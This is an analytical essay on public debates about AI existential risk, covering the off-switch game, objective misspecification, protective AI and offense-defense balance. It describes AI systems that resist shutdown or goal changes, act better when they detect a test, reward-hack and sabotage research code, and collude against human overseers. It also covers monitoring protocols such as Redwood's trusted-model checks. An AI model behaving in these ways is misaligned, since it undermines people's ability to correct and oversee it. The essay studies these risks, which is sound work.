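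LeCun added on stage, according to Video Highlight, that engineers would build a system about as smart as a mouse, make sure it behaves properly, and only then build a smarter one. Tegmark had already objected in his opening statement that this kind of refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence. LeCun answered that no superhuman intelligence will suddenly take over, because people build these systems gradually.

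That answer works only if good behavior in weaker machines reliably predicts good behavior in stronger ones. The turbojet is a slightly awkward example because engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft safety from crashes. Others could investigate after each crash, but Tegmark was worried about a failure that might leave no one to do so.

In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Pinker also began with cars, whose designers aim for more than speed and install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He therefore found the usual disaster stories "self-refuting", such as an AI that is told to cure cancer and gives everybody tumors to experiment on, or one that is told to control the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He argued that such stories require designers who would give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure, and a supposedly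 brilliant machine that pursues one goal regardless of everything else. Pinker also cited Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is just called building bridges, and said AI that avoids such idiocies is likewise just AI.

Pinker's car example is less reassuring than he suggested. Cars have always had brakes because a driver without them is in immediate trouble. But exhaust fumes mostly bothered other people, so American cars generally didn't get catalytic converters until the mid-1970s, after decades of smog and a federal law.

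Russell replied that the number of goals is "a complete red herring". However many goals a designer supplies, together they rank possible futures, and the machine will work toward the one ranked highest. A designer could list a thousand things that people care about and still leave out a million. Russell gave the example of the color of the sky, which nobody lists as a human value because nobody is proposing to change it. Many people would still be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

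He added that an optimizer will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme. Suppose the operators of a dam reward a machine for generating electricity and keeping the town dry, but forget the fish downstream. Every liter that bypasses the turbines for the fish slightly reduces the electricity generated, so the machine earns the most reward by releasing none, and the goal of keeping the town dry does not prevent this.

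Pinker did not address the argument about incomplete lists. He repeated that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and said engineers should test "the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell doubted that testing could give much confidence. He noted that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in division (which he misremembered as multiplication). Testing a very capable AI would be far harder, he argued, because it would require simulating the world and all the ways the system could use it.

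Pinker then argued, more convincingly, that the same things that make it hard to foresee everything a system might do should also make it hard for the system to become superintelligent in the way the stories assume. People are chaotic, and learning about the physical world takes slow experiments. Russell agreed that some imagined powers, such as predicting a person's life a century ahead, are nonsense, but he denied that this rules out machines with serious global consequences.

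Russell also conceded that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably see early signs and, if they could not solve the problem, restrict further development. This is close to LeCun's view that people will not build what they cannot make safe. But Russell thought people would respond this way only if they discussed how such systems could fail, as nuclear engineers ask what happens when molten sodium meets water. A speaker in Toronto, apparently Bengio, made the related point in his rebuttal that anyone who proposes ways to make AI safe has accepted that there is a problem.

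### Clicks and fossil fuels

The Facebook thread contains the longest debate over the "nobody would be so stupid" argument, with Facebook itself as the test case. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

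Russell said that people build such machines "all the time", because the standard approach to AI assumes a fixed and known objective. He mentioned social media systems that maximize clicks and a Google photo-labeling system that minimized its total number of errors. In 2015 that system labeled the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are Black, as gorillas. If the objective is the number of errors, that mistake counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog. Russell's last example, taken from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, was the fossil-fuel company that maximizes profit.

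LeCun answered that these problems belong to law, economics and ethics and have nothing to do with AI as such, and that people need a way to change objectives quickly when trouble appears. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop optimizing for clicks as evidence that correction works. Russell thought it proved his own point, because Facebook had stopped only after giving its platform the wrong objective. Although the platform was not super-smart, he wrote, it was super-powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. Russell granted that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset the objective, but he argued that the platform was presumably still optimizing some fixed objective within a profit-maximizing corporation,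 so the public could not switch it off.

LeCun called the episode "unremarkable". He argued that laws, contracts and incentives are always stand-ins for what people really want, and that people take measures when bad side effects emerge. He suggested that he and Russell perhaps agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change and people must change them when bad effects appear. Perhaps they also agreed that there should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children. LeCun thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". The archived text contains no reply from Russell to this list.

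Russell made the stronger argument about competence. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they deployed an objective that the company later abandoned. By his last reply, LeCun was no longer relying on designers to get the objective right, only on mistakes being corrected, and Facebook's change of objective supports him on that point. Neither man said how long the company used the wrong objective or how much damage it did, so readers can't judge from their exchange whether the correction came in time.

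The word "somehow" also leaves out the thread's original subject, instrumental convergence. Facebook could change its ranking software because the software had no means of resisting. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a more capable machine might resist being given a new goal because it would predict achieving less of its present one.

Russell recounted this exchange to Pinker in 2020 with a different ending. In his retelling, he asks why Facebook stopped using clicks, and LeCun replies that it was the incorrect objective. In the archived text, Russell answers his own question, and LeCun admits only that side effects emerged and that people dealt with them.

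LeCun stated that "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." In reply, Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. People created the corporation, which maximizes a fixed objective, without meaning to endanger humanity. Russell said fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of the human race.

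LeCun did not reply directly. His remarks about updating incentives apply to companies in general, but he did not mention fossil fuels or explain why the updating had failed in this case. He would have had trouble defending his statement, because earlier in the thread he had said that societies sometimes fail to correct the values of corporations and governments, and had called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

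When Russell raised the example of the fossil fuel industry in 2020, Pinker answered that people want energy, that coal, oil and gas supply it most conveniently, and that nobody has been charged for the harm done to others. This account is simpler than one in which a super-intelligent industry outwits everybody, and it gives customers their share of the responsibility. But unpaid external damage was what Russell had in mind. He had written in the thread that an externality is something missing from the stated objective that suffers when a system optimizes that objective. He thought pollution was the easy case, since governments can measure and tax it, but nobody has a good way to tax the manipulation of people's preferences.

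The thread ends with a comment by Bengio. He wrote that a badly chosen law or objective did limited, local damage while agents were weak. As machines and organizations gain power, they find loopholes more easily and each mistake does more harm, until one might threaten the whole of society. That leaves little time or warning to react. This is the most serious objection to LeCun's list, because one can accept every item on it and still doubt that corrections will arrive soon enough for faults more harmful than too much clickbait, where taking a few years to notice was tolerable.

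### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell wanted to stop relying on designers to get the objective right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his alternative as three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it does not know at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when such a robot would let a person switch it off.

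The robot in the game moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the human can approve it or press the off switch. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who knows the true value will approve a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule about switches, because the human will use it only to prevent harm.

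The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Russell's coffee robot was in that position, since a shutdown gave it no information about the value of coffee. Uncertainty alone would not have changed its behavior either, because a robot that cannot learn more about its reward can replace the uncertain reward with its average, here 2, and carry on as before.

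People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Deferring to the human and acting at once have equal value when the human's chance of being wrong, e, is 0.4, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad. If a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot that leans toward acting defers only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

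| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a human who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Sometimes a person should not be able to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and thought it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the robot is supposed to learn what people want, and the more confident it becomes that it has, the less human error it will tolerate before it resists being switched off. If it is 99% sure but wrong, it will be nearly as hard to stop as a robot with a fixed objective.

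Much of the later work has tested the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers a robot that cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a person who is not fully rational will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. That supports Russell, but uncertainty is not enough by itself, because the robot in the example is quite uncertain and still does not wait for a human who errs half the time.

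Other critics questioned whether the robot and the human want exactly the same thing and whether the robot loses nothing by asking. If interrupting the human lowers the payoff by more than 4 in the example, the robot acts without her.

Russell himself co-wrote one objection, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

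| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, a user with the old system should refuse, since she faces an even chance of +3 or −5. A user with the new system should agree, and the average result is 1. The best plan for both of them is for the assistant to run old-system code without asking, because the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and to ask only about new-system code, which could crash the computer. This raises the average to 1.75, but the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

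Nobody is worse off on average in that example, so the AI is not turning on its user. But she could not easily tell it from an AI that ignored her because it had misjudged her wishes. Obvious remedies can also backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a further condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted themselves. If the robot can learn what people want from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. Russell mentioned another problem to Pinker. Human preferences change, so a machine could satisfy them by altering people, and Russell had no theory of which alterations are acceptable.

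The skeptics hardly discussed the proposal. In the Facebook thread, Bengio said he liked it, while LeCun did not comment on the uncertainty. Pinker's alternative was to build tools for specific problems instead of machines that pursue general goals by any means, but Russell did not address this idea.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

By 2023 LeCun had his own proposal, which he presented in Toronto as "objective-driven AI". He had told Griffiths beforehand that current language models are "intrinsically unsafe". These models produce an answer piece by piece, without first making a plan and checking its consequences against a goal. LeCun's design, described in his 2022 position paper, checks the consequences before it acts. A world model predicts the result of a possible course of action, a cost module scores that result, and the machine searches for the course with the lowest cost. Safety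 constraints add to the cost of any plan that breaks them, so the machine should favor plans that comply. Designers would hard-wire some costs, and the machine would learn to predict others. LeCun also wanted to hard-wire emotions such as empathy.

The objective-driven design gives engineers an obvious place to put safeguards. But one of LeCun's better arguments from 2019 doesn't apply to it. He told Russell that existing systems carry out their tasks without regard to any objective, whereas an objective-driven machine uses its objective to choose every action. It is the kind of machine Russell had been describing, and its safety depends on its cost functions.

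The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that LeCun had left this part unsolved. The position paper offers brief suggestions for the hard-wired costs, but it does not specify them or show that a machine with such costs would be kind or controllable. Byrnes thought that following the suggestions would more likely produce a machine that does not care about human welfare and has reasons to escape control. He objected that nobody knows how to write costs that would make a highly capable machine safe, and that LeCun was treating this problem as a detail, though he did not claim that the design could never be safe.

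Empathy is a good example of the difficulty. To hard-wire it, an engineer must give the machine something to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. The machine will then look for the easiest way to raise that number, and flattering people may be easier than helping them.

LeCun had offered two ways around this in the Facebook thread. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the machine's handlers could teach it to behave. And when Bengio worried that very intelligent systems might foil people's attempts to set their objectives, LeCun said that people could build equally powerful systems to set them. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples from the fakes that a second neural network produces. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and LeCun did not answer this objection. If the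 discriminator stops learning while the second network keeps improving against it, the second network ends up producing the same thing over and over. A system trained to judge behavior could have the same weakness, because a more intelligent machine could find whatever it overrates.

LeCun does not seem to have replied to Byrnes in detail either. His closest answer is his remark to Griffiths that he had found a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Taken with the turbojet comparison, this is a reasonable defense. Nobody in 1930 could have specified a safe jet engine, and the right cost functions may become clear only as engineers build the machine. But a minute later LeCun said that he had a solution and so was not worried, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing whether it works. One of the speakers in Toronto said that programming a computer to do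 what people intend is still an open problem. The summary does not name the speaker, though Bengio had made the same point in his interview.

### Knowing what people meant

In a newspaper article, Mitchell (2019) argued that a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through its place in human society and culture, rather than being inserted by engineers. She held that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper how the machine pursued its objectives.

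She defended this view against Russell in their 2021 podcast debate. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell brought up King Midas, who lost his food and his family after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold. Giving a machine the single objective of maximizing clicks, he argued, likewise tells it that nothing else matters. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, reports that Mitchell said a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have. She thought it would therefore be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. In Toronto two years later, she called the idea of such a machine the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would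 understand that those who ask it to fix the climate would also like to survive. Pinker made much the same point when he remarked that AI without such idiocies is just AI.

Russell answered in the podcast with the orthogonality thesis, and added that it is very hard to write down in advance what "good" means. A speaker for the motion in Toronto argued that intelligence is only a tool, that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that it is naive to expect AI to care about people because it is smarter. A machine might understand perfectly that its makers had meant something else and still pursue the objective they gave it, just as a good con artist understands his victim's hopes and uses that understanding to take her money.

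Mitchell was aware of this distinction but doubted that it would hold for a highly intelligent machine. Her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, opens with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an old computer command designed to guess what a programmer had intended. In a passage reproduced in a forum post with nearly the same title, *What does it mean to align AI with human values*, she objected that most discussions imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but "remains oddly mechanical", waiting for humans to insert its goals. She was therefore rejecting the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence and decent values may develop together in anything raised among people, but the many clever, socially skilled people with cruel aims are evidence against her view.

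Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "intelligent." Russell told Pinker that there is no problem if the word means behaving as people would wish, but that nobody has explained how to build such a machine. The podcast's listener came to a similar conclusion about Mitchell, and thought the two debaters should have asked whether a machine could be very good at shaping the future without being friendly. Such a machine would be just as dangerous if people refused to call it intelligent.

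Language models have since provided half of what Mitchell described. They are good at working out what people mean, so a designer can give instructions in ordinary language and does not have to remember to mention the color of the sky. This also weakens the reply that a machine may know what people mean but not care, at least in its original form, in which somebody writes an objective before the machine understands people. Developers now train a model that already understands a great deal, and they can reward it for doing what people meant. They still have to choose what to reward and find out what the model has learned.

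### What happened when laboratories made corrections

In April 2025 OpenAI had an episode much like Facebook's, but it unfolded faster. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days.

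LeCun could fairly cite this as a success, since people noticed the fault and the company removed it in less than a week. But it reflects poorly on testing before release, since a large part of the public had to discover the problem. The fault was also easy to see, because flattery is irritating and the model's was undisguised.

In September of that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. In tests of one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the training may have been less effective than it looked.

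In November, Anthropic described models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research code. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behavior persisted when they worked as agents on longer tasks, so someone who checked only the conversations would have missed it. Anthropic found some corrections that worked better. One was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped it from generalizing from cheating to worse behavior. LeCun had said that objectives must be open to change, and in all three cases they were, but it was harder to find out whether the change had worked.

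Corrections can also cause new faults. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that a company deploys a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine everything the model does, and that those weights have to meet perhaps a hundred different requirements. A change meant to improve one, such as safety, will have "random downstream knock-on effects" on others that nobody anticipated. Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. But LeCun had expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify their objectives directly, and the changes Shah describes are much less precise.

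## Whether protective AI could stop dangerous AI

Skeptics also proposed protective AI as a backup in case designers got a machine's objective wrong. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun told Russell that if the safeguards failed, he had a list of "escalating solutions" to prevent a catastrophe. One was a second machine designed solely to neutralize the dangerous one. He wrote that, given similar computing resources, the second machine would win every time because "specialized machines always beat general ones". Zador imagined protector robots, at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose only goal was to stop other robots from killing people.

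In a 2023 pre-debate interview that The Hub transcribed, LeCun said that if bad actors have powerful AI, good people will have more powerful AI, because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". His earlier argument relied instead on specialization and assumed that both machines had equal resources.

Neither Russell nor anyone else in the thread directly answered the claim about specialists. Proponents said more about whether a protective machine would itself be safe.

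### Physical attack

LeCun also thought people could stop a dangerous machine without building another one. He wrote that physics limits the power of even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. Attackers would not need much intelligence, he argued, since a virus has almost none and can still kill a person. Nobody in the thread replied to this argument either.

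The argument works well for a machine that runs in one building and needs its electricity, provided people realize in time that they have to cut the power, but less well for a program that has copied itself to computers elsewhere. People may also hesitate to destroy a machine they depend on. If it runs a country's hospitals and power grid, switching it off could kill people even if it does not resist.

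Bengio used a virus to make the opposite point in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he published two days after the Munk Debate. He argued that an AI could be catastrophic without surpassing people at everything, because even a virus could destroy humanity. The two arguments are compatible. If a simple attacker can kill a more intelligent victim, people might be able to stop a superintelligence, but even a fairly limited AI might be able to defeat humanity.

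### Specialists, generalists and numbers

Chess offers some support for LeCun's rule. In 2023 a chess program on an ordinary phone could easily beat the best language models, which used far more computing power. But the rule has exceptions. That same year Bloomberg introduced a language model trained on a large collection of financial documents, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, soon did better on several financial tests.

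Chess also has fixed rules, and a chess program cannot stop an opponent from unplugging it. A rogue superintelligence could choose between hacking, fraud, persuasion and biological weapons, and a protector would have to recognize all of them, which would make it less specialized. LeCun might have replied that the protector only has to find and disable the rogue's hardware, which is a narrower job than anything the rogue is trying to do. That reply would be reasonable if the rogue could not hide and did not act first.

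The condition about similar computing resources is just as important. Bengio agreed in his FAQ that a large and diverse set of safe AIs, about as intelligent as a rogue AI, should help to counter it. He was most worried that someone would find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already exist, and get a system far ahead of all others. The people in charge of it would then have "something like dynamite in their hands", and there would be no comparable protective AI until others caught up. How long that would take depends on how sudden the advance is, a question the debaters disputed separately.

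Hotz and Yudkowsky argued in August 2023 about whether numbers could make up for such a gap. They discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of people, however practiced, could beat Stockfish 15, a leading chess program. He compared people to planets, AIs that help them to moons, and the most powerful AIs to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons adds up to a sun.

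The example of chess supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument, because ten thousand mediocre suggestions do not combine into one brilliant move. Numbers help much more when the work can be divided, as when police search a city. Stopping a rogue AI would probably involve both kinds of work, so the good people, who LeCun says are more numerous, would have an advantage in finding it but perhaps none in outthinking it.

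### Whether the protector would be safe

Bengio took Russell's joke about the NRA to mean that protector robots could leave people worse off, because the robots carry weapons and can have the same misaligned values as the machines they guard against. LeCun replied that defensive AI would be more like police than soldiers, with "jurisdiction" over AI systems but not humans.

That restriction is sensible, but it is another instruction a very capable machine has to follow as its makers intended. It is also hard to apply, because shutting down a rogue program on a hospital's computers affects patients. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the opposite problem. A defensive AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does, so LeCun's "good AI" might not be allowed to stop the bad one.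 A government could legalize this, but it would then have to decide how much force a machine may use on other people's computers.

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who had criticized LeCun's objective-driven design, made the most direct objection after the Munk Debate. He argued that good people can use powerful good AIs against bad ones only if powerful good AIs exist, and that there may be none if nobody knows how to align them, however numerous and rich the good people are. Bengio likewise wrote in his FAQ that using AI against rogue AI probably requires safe and aligned AI first. LeCun had a partial answer, because he believed he knew roughly how to build a controllable machine. But in that case, protective AI cannot be a fallback if alignment fails, because it depends on alignment having succeeded at least once.

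LeCun suggested that one AI could supervise another, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, but this runs into a similar difficulty. Bengio objected that such learned judges tend to be biased, and described how engineers cope with this in a related method called actor-critic learning. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how well things will go. Engineers subtract the critic's estimate from the reward the actor receives, which makes learning less noisy, rather than using the estimate as the objective.

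If action A earns 10 and action B earns 8, but the critic mistakenly values B at 12, an actor that learns from the critic's scores will choose B. If the critic instead supplies only a baseline to subtract from both actions' true rewards, its mistakes cancel out when the actions are compared. A baseline of 9 leaves A with +1 and B with −1, while a badly wrong baseline of 5 leaves them with +5 and +3, so A is still 2 ahead. However, this remedy requires a true reward. A game's score provides one, but there is no comparable measure of a machine's moral behavior, which is why LeCun wanted another AI to judge it.

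Bengio's point does not rule out protective AI, and researchers have since found more modest uses for it. In December 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 write programs while trying to hide flaws in them. The weaker GPT-3.5, which the researchers trusted not to scheme, looked for suspicious code, and people checked a small share of the programs. This worked substantially better than simpler precautions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would only estimate the probability that another system's planned action causes harm. A safeguard would reject the action if the probability was too high. This is fairly close to what LeCun suggested in 2019. The main difference is that Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, so that it has less reason to turn against the people it protects.

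### Malicious users

A protector might also have to stop people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Bengio asked in the 2019 thread how anyone could guarantee that nobody would unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. Tegmark made such misuse one of his main arguments in Toronto. He had told Griffiths beforehand that some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible, and that many of them would probably tell a superintelligent AI to do that. Making AI obey its owner would not prevent harm that the owner intends. According to Video Highlight, Tegmark used his rebuttal to ask LeCun how he would stop people from misusing AI this way.

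According to the summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun answered that the good guys will have superior AI. A speaker on stage, apparently LeCun, conceded that attackers sometimes have the advantage but saw no reason to think they always would with AI. He gave the example of content moderation, where social networks rely heavily on AI to remove hate speech and propaganda, and the share of harmful content it removes automatically has risen a great deal.

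But moderation is unusually tolerant of failures. A platform can reasonably call a filter a success if it removes 990 of a thousand violent posts, but a defense against engineered pathogens has failed if ten of a thousand attempts to release one get through. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy than defensive ones, partly because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination. That argument allows for exceptions, but LeCun's claim about good people holds only if their greater resources outweigh any advantage offense has.

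Bengio set out the problem as a calculation in his FAQ. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. If so, P(B) is the chance that someone intentionally gives it a catastrophic goal, and P(C) is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defenses then protect humanity. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

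P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If the first three probabilities are all 50% and the defenses work half the time, the risk is about 19%. If the defenses work 90% of the time, the risk falls to about 4%. For threats from malicious users, LeCun and Mitchell both put P(D), the probability that the defenses work, close to 1. LeCun expected better AI to provide the defenses, while Mitchell thought society already had most of the necessary defenses.

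In her interview with Griffiths, Mitchell called the bad-actor scenario the other side's only plausible one. She said that complex systems are fragile but resilient, and that institutions and technologies form "layers of complexity" that protect society against sudden shocks. On stage she argued that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because information about making weapons is already online. She said the group could destroy humanity only if a series of highly improbable events let it get past all the barriers.

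Mitchell's argument has an advantage over LeCun's, since police, hospitals and quarantine rules do not have to be aligned. It also explains why so few people have caused mass deaths with published information. Something else must be stopping them, such as a lack of skill, patience, helpers or materials. An AI that can plan experiments and correct mistakes would supply some of the skill, and it would not need to be persuaded to help. Bengio objected more broadly in his FAQ that society developed its defenses against humans, and that nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. Mitchell did not expect such an intelligence in the foreseeable future, so the two were partly assessing different attackers.

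### Wide access or restriction

Bengio added that cutting the number of people with access to a dangerous AI by a factor of a thousand would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one tries is 63% with a million users and 0.1% with a thousand. The risk falls by a smaller factor if users are more dangerous. If each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the same restriction lowers the probability from near certainty to about 10%.

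LeCun said in his opening statement that future AI should resemble Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to it and checking it. That could make AI more trustworthy, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that good people will have more powerful AI. If everyone can download the same model, good people can only gain an advantage by running it on more computers or using it more skillfully. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Bengio said downloadable models speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power more widely. But he said it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them, because anyone can delete the code that contains the safety conditions or retrain the model to ignore those conditions.

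Hotz defended wide access to AI in a 2023 debate on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Hotz thought truly aligned AI was impossible and that AIs would inevitably pursue power. He therefore wanted to distribute AI so widely that no single system could dominate. Leahy considered alignment a solvable technical problem and wanted safeguards first, including limits on dangerous knowledge. Hotz objected that openness keeps governments from overreaching.

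Each debater had a good answer to the danger he feared most. Wide access to powerful AI makes it harder for one government or company to rule everyone else, while restricting access makes it harder for a lone attacker to get a weapon. The choice between these policies depends largely on whether defense is easier than attack. If it is, each new owner of a powerful AI is another potential defender. Otherwise, each is another person the defenders have to stop, and the good intentions of the other owners do not help much.

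### Whether AIs would check one another

Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed most over Hotz's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Hotz asked why a conflict would pit machines against people when people mostly fight other people. He expected to have AIs and other humans on his side. Yudkowsky thought sufficiently intelligent machines would avoid fighting one another because war wastes resources and they would be smart enough to agree on how to divide resources without it. He thought they would have no need to include humans in the agreement.

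They tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of why two parties can fail to cooperate even when both would benefit. Suppose two AIs have agreed not to attack each other, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show what each AI gets, with the first AI's result first.

| | Second AI keeps the agreement | Second AI breaks it |
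|---|---|---|
| **First AI keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First AI breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two AIs that agree to cooperate get 3 each if both keep the agreement. But each gets more by breaking it, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it), so both break it and get 1 each. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz wrote that he was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape this result. Yudkowsky believed that superintelligences would find a way.

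Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked out one way for two programs to cooperate in theory. They read each other's source code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Under the right conditions, both find the proof. Hotz acknowledged the result but thought it irrelevant to practical AIs, which he expected to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge tables of numbers about which nobody can prove such things. He also said that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code. An AI that did receive code would have to make sure that the other side was really running it.

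Hotz was right that the theorem does not describe AI as people build it now. But people cooperate without reading one another's minds, often because they expect to meet again. If each AI will punish a broken agreement by never cooperating again, neither gains by breaking it in this example as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Repetition does not help if the first betrayal destroys the victim, and Hotz could fairly say that a war between superintelligences might be like that. Copies of a single model have another reason to cooperate, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. To guard against this possibility, Redwood Research tested ways of catching collusion when one copy of GPT-4 checked another's code.

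Hotz also argued that if AIs can cooperate reliably, somebody must have solved alignment. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could solve it. The AIs might then be able to trust one another even though people still could not trust them.

It is less clear why people should feel safer if Hotz is right. Patel, the moderator, asked him how constant fighting among AIs would save humanity. Hotz had said that he would fight back, and that an AI in search of matter would start with easier targets, such as Jupiter. He expected this to happen slowly enough to leave the problem to future generations. But existential risk concerns future generations as much as present ones, so leaving the problem to them is not much of a defense. A year later, Bengio observed in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that negotiated deals work only when neither side can be confident of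 defeating the other. Rival AIs might be evenly matched and have good reason to bargain with each other, but people could be too weak for the AIs to need their consent.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Computer security now partly tests LeCun's claim, because attackers and defenders both use capable AI. In November 2024, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that the developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. Defenders have sometimes had access to capable AI before attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organizations so that they could secure their software.

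AI has helped attackers too. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make parts of cyberattacks more effective and efficient, which would make attacks more frequent and intense. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. This gives LeCun and Mitchell's position some support, but defenses may not fully explain the failures, because Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work.

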